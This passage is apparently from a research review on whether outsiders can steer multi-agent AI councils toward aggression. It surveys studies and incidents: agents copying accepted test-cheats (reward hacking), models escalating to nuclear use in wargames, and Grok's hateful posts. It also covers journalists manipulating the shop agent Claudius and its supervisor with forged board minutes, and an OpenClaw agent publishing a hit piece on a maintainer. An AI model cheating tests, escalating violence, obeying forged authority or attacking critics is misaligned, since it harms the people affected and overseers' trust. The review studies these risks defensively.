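The dissenter spoke only once, unlike the extremists in the study by Chen and colleagues. YS also collected private views before the discussion, so the experiment can't show whether a secret vote at the end would have brought the opposition back.

### Copying what the record accepts

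An agent can influence others without arguing for anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. Vaid counted the last option as cheating.

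When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of each member's code from the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a later experiment, adding a single accepted cheat to the record was often enough to make agents cheat much more. The cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

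Seeing a teammate cheat influenced agents more than the teammate's recommendation to cheat. When the teammate also posted a message recommending the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. That comparison may overstate one neighbour's influence, because by the later rounds some of an agent's cheating neighbours could have copied that agent. But in the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating also rose from 11% in the first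 round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In separate teams of 256 with an empty record, only two of 159 agents cheated.

These results make the council's constitution a more worrying route for steering the agents than the debates, because it would be a record of accepted decisions. The characters might treat one approved seizure as permission for the next. Vaid found that agents who copied a cheat often gave as their reason that it had been accepted before. A log of rejected proposals might carry some of the same risk.

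However, every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat showed the agents the only way to pass it. A past seizure would tempt the council in the same way only if its members had a goal they couldn't reach peacefully, for example, if they had been told to secure more land.

Whether agents cheated again also depended on what remained in the context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they were still in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

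Honest agents could slow the spread by speaking up. In one test, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat and getting no warning. The number fell to 12 when one teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, and to two after a second warning. The warning worked much less well when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. 82% of agents then still cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. A Gandhi who objects before the council adopts its first aggressive clause may achieve far more than one who objects afterwards.

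### What a resident lacks

Planted agents speak as colleagues in every round and are instructed to hold one position, so the other agents cannot talk them out of it. A resident's proposal may enter the debate only once and then be overshadowed by the speeches that follow.

A council member that a resident has persuaded holds its new position less firmly than any of these agents. Its system prompt still describes its old character, and the other members can persuade it to change back. In the averaging model, its anchor is on the peaceful side, while a planted extremist's is at the far end of the scale. The experiments with fixed extremists therefore probably overstate how much one converted member would influence the rest.

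These simulations apply more directly if residents elect a Caesar, who would have a conqueror's system prompt and take part in every debate. The Caesar would hold one of 17 seats, about 6% of the council, which is close to the 5% of agents that were extremists in most of Chen and colleagues' runs.

Outsiders who can't plant an agent may still have some influence. *GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reaching 10% of the agents in a simulated community through ordinary posts widened the community's divisions. This wouldn't necessarily help a resident who wants conquest, because a more divided council might find it harder to agree on anything, including an attack.

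## Simulated conflicts and games: do agents become more aggressive?

Agents whose opinions become more extreme might still not vote for an attack. Researchers test whether agents choose force by putting them in simulated conflicts where force is an option.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports an early test of five models. Eight agents each led a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models escalated in some form. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

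### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored all-out nuclear war at 1,000 points, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. Occasionally the software replaced an action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and informed only the side whose action had been replaced.

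The table shows the percentage of its games in which each model reached each of three levels. Tactical weapons are for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

The first column probably overstates how often models fired a weapon. It counts every action worth 450 points or more, including some that are only threats, such as a strategic threat at 850. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It chose actions worth 950 and 725, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Gemini chose all-out war once.

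Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in about 650 moves, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its typical highest action was worth 175 points without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Payne suggests that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. However, the deadlines were part of scenarios that included a fight for a regime's survival and fear of a first strike, so GPT-5.2 may have reacted to the stakes as much as to the deadline. A resident could introduce both high stakes and a deadline, for example by claiming that a neighbour will occupy the reef on Friday.

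### How far wording changes the choice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a state in 76 crises written by international relations experts. The models could advise the state not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers put different nuclear-armed states in the same crisis, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked each question five times with the options shuffled.

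Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model.

The share of nuclear answers depended strongly on which state a model was advising. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Adding two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, had less effect. It increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change it significantly for the other five models.

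Some of the difference between states may reflect their real policies. In a sample the researchers read, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Even so, the result suggests that a resident might gain more from changing how the constitution describes the island than from adding urgent language to a proposal.

Asking the same question again also changed many answers. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a character chooses force 20% of the time and a resident submits the same proposal five times, there is a 67% chance that the character chooses force at least once. A majority vote would filter out most of this randomness. If 17 such characters voted independently, nine or more would choose force only about 0.3% of the time. But a majority vote wouldn't filter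 out the effect of a wording that made all 17 more likely to choose force.

The language of a prompt can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country in the last round of a board game about a disputed resource. The country had armed its nuclear weapons, and its opponent had none and couldn't retaliate, so launching guaranteed a win. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often five of the models launched when their side was already winning and didn't need to, as a percentage of about 30 runs.

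| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 97 |

Some models were more restrained in Japanese, but Gemini launched every time in French and Portuguese. The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 40% of the time. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%.

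Sonnet's reasoning may help explain why. In the 30 English runs without that instruction, it launched in 1 of the 13 where it used moral words such as "civilians", and in 11 of the other 17. If such words influence the decision, a Gandhi character could restrain the council just by mentioning the harm to people. But the model writes its reasons and its decision together, so the words may only reflect a choice it was going to make anyway.

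GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of this game, which had a defenceless opponent, a final round and a leadership that expected to win. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, it chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. The setting makes so much difference that no single percentage can describe how aggressive a model is.

Newer models can still be sensitive to small changes in a scenario. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models to lead a fictional country. An enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians, and destroying the battery in time would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, in 21 when they came from a fictional country, and in none when they were American. Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern. The GPT, Grok, Mistral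 and Kimi models struck most of the time whatever the nationality. This is a small test of one dilemma, but it suggests that a council's choice could depend on which neighbour a proposal names.

### Picking up hostility from another player

These experiments measure single choices or single games. A lasting change would require one agent's hostility to alter how other agents answer more generally. The nearest test of this is *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), which uses "misalignment contagion" to mean bad behaviour that spreads from one model to another through interaction alone.

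Three agents played five rounds of a game. In each round, they exchanged short messages and then decided separately whether to cooperate with each opponent. There were three games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.
- In chicken, two players who both give way get six points each, and two who both refuse get nothing. If only one refuses, it gets seven and the other gets two.
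- In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get four points each. A player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, while hunting a hare always earns something.

The default agent's prompt described it only as a competitive game player. A benevolent agent's prompt added that it valued honesty and other players' well-being, and a malicious agent's prompt said it aimed to win by any means, including lies. Before and after each game, the default agent answered yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits. Its score for each trait was the share of its answers that matched the trait.

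The table shows the percentage-point change in the default agent's score for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. The last two columns also come from games with a malicious and a benevolent player.

| Model | Three default players | With malicious and benevolent players | Prompt repeated | Prompt repeated with trait reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
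| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

Llama's psychopathy score rose by 35 points in the mixed games and by 17 in games with only default players. Contagion in this sense clearly affected Llama and DeepSeek, but not the other two models. More than half of DeepSeek's rise in Machiavellianism also occurred in games without a malicious player, so competition alone accounts for much of that rise.

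The agents answered the second set of questionnaires with the game still in their context, so they may have been continuing the role they had just played. The experiment can't show whether the change would last in a new conversation. A higher questionnaire score also doesn't show that an agent would vote for war.

The last two columns show the remedies. Repeating the system prompt before every reply made things worse. Chang and colleagues think this is because the prompt leaves out the cooperative habits that a model learns in training. A simpler explanation is that each repetition reminded the agent that it was a competitive player. If so, repeating Gandhi's description might work much better.

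Their own method adds those missing habits. Before the game, the software finds the traits for which the model gives the matching answer at least 85% of the time. Each time the prompt is repeated, the software adds a statement from those questionnaires, such as that treating people with kindness and respect is important. This removed most of the rise in Machiavellianism, but Llama's score for believing that the ends justify the means still rose by 20 points.

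Some of the improvement may be superficial, because the reminders come from the same collection of questionnaires that the researchers used for scoring. The method also preserves whatever traits an agent starts with, so a Sun Tzu agent that was warlike at the first meeting would get regular reminders to stay warlike.

### Threats to safety and threats to values

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, tested what makes agents hostile to another group. They divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two groups and ran the town for three simulated days. The software repeatedly inserted beliefs into each agent's context that the other group threatened its safety and resources (a realistic threat) or its values and traditions (a symbolic threat). Different runs had one kind of threat, both or neither.

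A realistic threat increased hostile actions about twice as much as a symbolic one. Once agents faced a realistic threat, adding a symbolic one had almost no further effect. A resident might therefore provoke more hostility by reporting that neighbours are stealing the island's fish than by complaining that they have insulted its flag.

Because the researchers assigned the beliefs, they could attribute differences between the runs to those beliefs. They also looked for a cause inside the model by building a hostility vector, similar to a persona vector. Pushing the model in that direction raised the hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Pushing it toward either kind of threat also raised hostility, but much less.

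Agents committed fewer hostile acts in the hour after friendly contact with the other group. The researchers didn't control this contact, so calmer agents may simply have been more sociable. Hateful language didn't predict later hostile acts, which suggests that fierce speeches would be a poor predictor of how a council will vote.

Hostility peaked early and then declined, even though the software kept inserting the threats. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found the opposite in 90 simulated military crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. A measure of the civilian harm the models tolerated in their strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. But in a war the other side also keeps attacking, so the models may have been responding to a worsening conflict without any change in disposition.

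The town ran on Mistral models, which the researchers chose because ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. A council built on ChatGPT or Claude might react less to the same threats.

### Hawks, doves and the other members

In a council that includes Sun Tzu and Gandhi, the written personas may affect how readily the agents use force. No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of a hawk, a dove and a historical commander in the same crisis. However, *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), a simulation of the world wars, includes instructions for aggressive countries to declare war promptly when it serves their ambitions, and for conservative countries to be cautious and consider whether they could reverse an action.

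The leaders in Payne's simulation also had personalities. The briefing described one as unpredictable, and Gemini's stated reasons for its moves included this trait, so its erratic play may partly have come from playing the character as described.

A simulated society from 2026 allows a rough comparison of role and model. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five towns of ten agents for up to 15 days. The rules banned violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three and nothing enforced the rules. Four towns each ran on a single model:

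- The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no crimes, and all ten survived.
- The Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 crimes, by Fortune (2026)'s count, and all were dead within four days.
- The Gemini 3 Flash agents committed crimes throughout, at a nearly constant rate, and all survived.
- The GPT-5-mini agents were rarely violent, but they failed to organise and all died.

An agent with the role of risk researcher broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok, but in only 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the fifth, mixed town. That could mean the model matters more than the role, although these roles were jobs rather than temperaments. A prompt can make one agent much more violent than the rest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents, and in one of its studies, one agent whose prompt triggered its behavior committed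 at least 86% of the crimes.

In the mixed town, the Grok agents' crime rate fell from 4.6% of actions to 0.4%. The Gemini agents' rate fell slightly, and the Claude agents' rose from zero to 0.04%, or three crimes in 8,168 actions. Violence therefore didn't spread much from the worst agents to the best, and the Grok agents may have become calmer in peaceful company. But these figures come from one run of each town. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, so even agents on the same model can behave very differently.

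### Are these fair tests?

Models might choose force more freely because they think they are playing a game. Touchent's experiment gives some support for this. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is partial evidence against the objection. They asked models for advice to real states, and the models rarely refused and still often threatened nuclear force. But those questions were also hypothetical, and a council of famous dead leaders may look more like a game to a model than a request from a defence ministry would.

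Another objection is that the scenarios invite escalation. In Payne's games, Claude justified one nuclear threat by citing the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again". *Position* (Matlin, 2026) warns that a model acting as umpire can also add escalation when it decides what an action leads to. League and Dawson ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players, and their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), says that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

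Some data go against this objection. Rivera and colleagues included a neutral starting condition, and the models escalated from that too. Payne's setup didn't force models to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself in an alliance crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. To check whether their fixed options had excluded milder answers, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The Grok and Gemini towns became violent without any war scenario.

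A more serious gap is that no data cover a persistent outside participant. The malicious player in the experiment by Chang and colleagues was a member of the game and had only five rounds. The sentences added in the nuclear benchmark appeared once, in a single question. The threat messages in the virtual town came closest, since the agents received them throughout the three days, but the software presented them as the agents' own beliefs. A resident, by contrast, can only make claims that a character is free to doubt, unless the council's software saves them in the character's notes as facts.

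## Deployed agents that users pushed off course

The simulated conflicts had no persistent outside participant, but several deployed agents have had many. Most of these people were trying to get offensive tweets or free snacks, not to start a war. Their successes show that users can push an agent off course, but not how often they do, because failed attempts rarely make the news. Microsoft mentioned in its apology for the chatbot Tay, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that some 40 million people were using its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce.

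An agent may behave badly after talking to users for reasons other than gradual steering. The operator may have changed its instructions, the company may have trained it on users' messages, or it may be playing a role that a user openly requested. Most of the cases below involve more than one of these.

### Tay and Grok

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was soon posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a weakness it had overlooked.

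Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users typed "repeat after me", and that Tay repeated the phrase that followed and added it to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase is only dictation, but adding it to the vocabulary would be learning from user data. Vanian (2016) wrote in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft intended Tay to learn more as more people chatted with it. Neither explanation fits a council whose model keeps the same weights however long residents talk to it, so Tay provides little evidence on the present question.

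Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to posts on the social network X, is a more relevant case. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked some of these replies. In an exchange about a troll account's post, one user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Other replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

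xAI, which owns Grok, had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. Over the 4 July weekend, the company told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) reported that users were complaining of a shift to the right. Late on 7 July, a software update accidentally restored some old instructions. xAI blamed this second change in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

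xAI said it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible, three of which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the instructions also made Grok imitate earlier posts in the same thread, including hateful ones. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, emphasized the users' role more and said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

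Both accounts can be true, because users supplied the hateful text and the operator gave Grok a reason to copy it. Gemini copied harmful documents when Liu and colleagues told it to continue in the same manner, and the instruction to reflect a post's tone may have had a similar effect on Grok. A council's operator could make the same mistake by telling the characters to reflect the residents' mood.

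The update was live for only 16 hours, and a few posts in a thread could be enough to push Grok off course, so this wasn't gradual steering. xAI disabled Grok's replies, removed the old instructions and published the new system prompt.

Two other 2025 episodes show the alternatives more clearly. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, so users had no part in it. In June, Musk invited X users to post "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for training Grok. Many of the replies were false. Training on them would count as learning from user data, but nobody seems to have linked the replies to the July posts.

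Grok 4, the next version, gave its surname as Hitler, probably because it had found what people were writing about "MechaHitler". Willison describes an instruction added to stop this, which told Grok not to trust the web or X about its own identity. A council character that searches the web could similarly pick up a warlike reputation from news stories about itself, even exaggerated ones.

### An AI shopkeeper and its manager

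Anthropic's shopkeeping agent is the closest match to the council, because a few people spent days trying to influence one persona and a second agent supervised it. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack.

Staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned offering a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

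The same customers also ordered sensitive items and tried to get instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant discounts. If so, the staff got discounts by pushing the model in a direction it already leaned, while the requests it refused went against its safety training. A resident who openly asks for conquest would also be pushing against that safety training.

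Claudius could also go off course without users pushing it. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing an explanation involving April Fool's Day. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. If someone had been trying that week to convince Claudius that it was human, they would have appeared to succeed.

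Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models and added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour may not have caused all of this, since better prompts also helped and staff had begun to tire of asking.

Seymour, the supervisor, approved requests for generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A council whose characters all run on one model could have the same problem.

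During a vote on Seymour's name, one employee told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in and restore Seymour. In a council with elections, residents who can't persuade a character to support conquest might still convince it that the other residents have already voted for conquest.

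### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the three weeks in an article that To Vima also published.

The first version of Claudius kept to its rules while only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, but it resisted less after nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", with everything free for a day. Next, Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and said it had to stop charging. Claudius set all its prices to zero.

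Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. It offered to order stun guns and pepper spray. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

After a week, Anthropic installed the second version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour as its manager. For a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then Long produced a document stating that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She added forged minutes in which a board suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these claims on to Seymour, and after the two discussed them, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

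A single outsider got a message to one agent, which passed it to its supervisor, and both changed what they did. That covers three of the five links in the chain from a resident to an aggressive decision: the input influenced one agent, the influence spread, and it changed actions. The change wasn't toward aggression, and it's unclear whether it would have lasted, because Andon shut the shop down at the end of the trial.

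Gradual steering explains only part of the result. Long's 140 messages are the best example, although Claudius may have been playing along with an obvious joke. Barry's fake rule and Long's forged minutes gave the agents false information about what they had to do, and this worked much faster. A resident could try the same thing with a fake constitutional amendment.

Anthropic and Andon offered another explanation, that the model may have lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled its context. There was no second shop with equally talkative but honest customers, so nobody can tell how much of the failure came from the journalists' tricks and how much from the length of the context. Claudius also told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, which it couldn't have done. Anthropic said the model had fewer guardrails than the one it offers to the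 public.

Despite the losses, the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafés by June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

### Who was behind the hostile posts on Moltbook?

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there had founded a crustacean-themed religion and posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. If those posts had grown out of conversations among agents, they would be strong evidence that groups of agents can become hostile without outside influence.

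In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) argues that people were behind most of the dramatic posts. Most agents on Moltbook run on a program called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent that posts on this schedule leaves similar gaps between its posts, but the gaps become irregular when a person tells it to post. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average. Gaps of exactly four hours give a score of 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours, which also average four hours, give a score above 1.

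Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest scored in between, including the first agent to post anti-human content, which scored 0.88.

Li's main evidence about the manifestos therefore comes from the aftermath of a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours. Operators had to log their agents in again, and the share of anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. Li concludes that these posts depended on people. But posts about consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency also fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3, so fading novelty may explain part of the drop.

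The timing method has weaknesses too. Li says irregular agents returned first because people had to log them in, but elsewhere says regular agents surged because they needed no manual reconfiguration. These explanations can't both be right if every agent had to log in again. The method also can't detect an operator who writes a hostile character and then leaves the agent to post on schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that a harmful post on Moltbook doesn't necessarily reflect an agent's own intent, because operators write the files that set its beliefs and personality.

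The breach gave more direct evidence of human involvement. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news outlet 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. Li also traced 32% of comments in the early data to four accounts that one person probably controlled, and almost all of these comments appeared on a single day. One resident could similarly flood a council that accepts unlimited messages.

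The influence of posts prompted by people may fade quickly once agents start replying to each other. In 267 longer threads, Li found that the characteristics of posts that people had probably prompted weakened by half with every 0.58 steps down a chain of replies. At that rate, about 9% would remain after two steps. This is encouraging, but Moltbook agents mostly comment once and move on, whereas council members would have to discuss a proposal until they voted.

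Hostile language was rare overall. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), Brach, Beltoft and colleagues analysed 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and found that anger was the main emotion in only 63. Jiang and colleagues, cited in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), had earlier classified 27% of 44,000 posts as harmful, but they were measuring harm rather than anger, and a scam or a call to replace humanity can be calm in tone. They found higher risks in discussions about governance, which is what a council would spend its time on.

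Brach and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the agents' posts, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.37 to 0.19. Training on the same amount of text that people wrote on Reddit lowered it to 0.21. The agents' posts were therefore not much worse as training data than people's posts, though without the Reddit comparison the fall would have looked like contamination by hostile agents.

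### How much does a personality file control?

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md and adds it to the system prompt at the start of each session. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this file affects an agent on Moltbook. They ran 13 agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four had different personality files, four ran on different models, four had different rules about autonomy and memory, and one kept the default settings.

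The table compares the four personalities with the default agent. All five ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Disagreement phrases include "I disagree" as well as "however" and "but".

| Personality | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 9 | 3 |
| Mirror | 84 | 8 |
| Default | 92 | 11 |
| Contrarian | 122 | 33 |
| Explainer | 261 | 11 |

Changing the model had less effect, with averages from 96 to 216 words and 14 to 20 disagreement phrases. Changing the rules had the least effect on length. The comparison between models is slightly imperfect because those agents also received a slightly different instruction at the start of each session, which didn't mention their personality.

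The wide spread partly reflects how well the agents followed instructions. For example, the Oracle's file told it to speak rarely, and it wrote very little. Each personality had only one agent, and Wilson and colleagues measured style and choice of forum, not aims or hostility. They reported averages for the whole week, so a slow drift wouldn't show up. The result supports the narrower conclusion that an operator's short description can keep an agent argumentative among thousands of strangers.

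Other agents and an audience may still influence an agent. Brach and colleagues describe a study by Feng and colleagues in which Moltbook agents drifted from their assigned roles and posted more of the kind of content that received upvotes. If residents can applaud the council's speeches and the characters see the applause, a few residents could reward Churchill whenever he sounds fierce, without submitting any proposals themselves.

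### An agent that attacked a critic, and newer cases

Wilson and colleagues didn't let their agents edit their own personality files, because of an incident in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh investigated the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog.

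The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, denied ordering the attack, and published the personality file. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack people. It ended with an invitation for the agent to update the file.

The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared, and said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. The agent may have made its own character more combative after reading other agents' posts. That would be close to gradual steering, although nobody intended it. But the operator may have written the whole file. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own (whoever wrote the file), a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that there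 was no agent at all. The agent posted an apology, but the operator left it running for six days after the attack and shut it down only after Shambaugh asked.

No incident from the second half of 2026 seems to show users turning an agent's aims hostile. One small case occurred in August in the AI Village, a public project where several AI agents work together and people can message them. A user asked Claude Opus 4.5 to tell Claude Opus 4.6 to send all its mana, a kind of play money, to someone else. Opus 4.5 passed the request on, but Opus 4.6 refused to act on "a relayed message", according to floomf2653's *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. Someone had hacked Opus 4.6's account shortly before, which may have made it more cautious. Seymour Cash, by contrast, had given in when a colleague passed on an outsider's claim.

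The deployment most like Sensay's plan seems to have been peaceful. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes an experiment in which agents representing residents debated in 469 public posts and worked on a constitution. The agents invented personal details, attributed made-up ideas to the people they represented and used up shared credits. None of the reported failures involved hostility, but there is no sign that any resident tried to provoke it.

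## Tests of ways to keep agents steady

The simplest way to keep a character steady is to repeat its description during the conversation. Unlike limiting a model's movement along the Assistant Axis, this doesn't require access to the model's internal activity. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different reminders and timings.

### Reminders of the persona

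Four models each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. The researchers chose ADHD because it has well-defined symptoms that show up in conversation. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54.

Some students received their whole description again, and others got two sentences telling them to remember their persona. These reminders came either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In another version, a monitor model identified which symptoms had faded or become exaggerated and wrote a specific instruction for the student's next reply.

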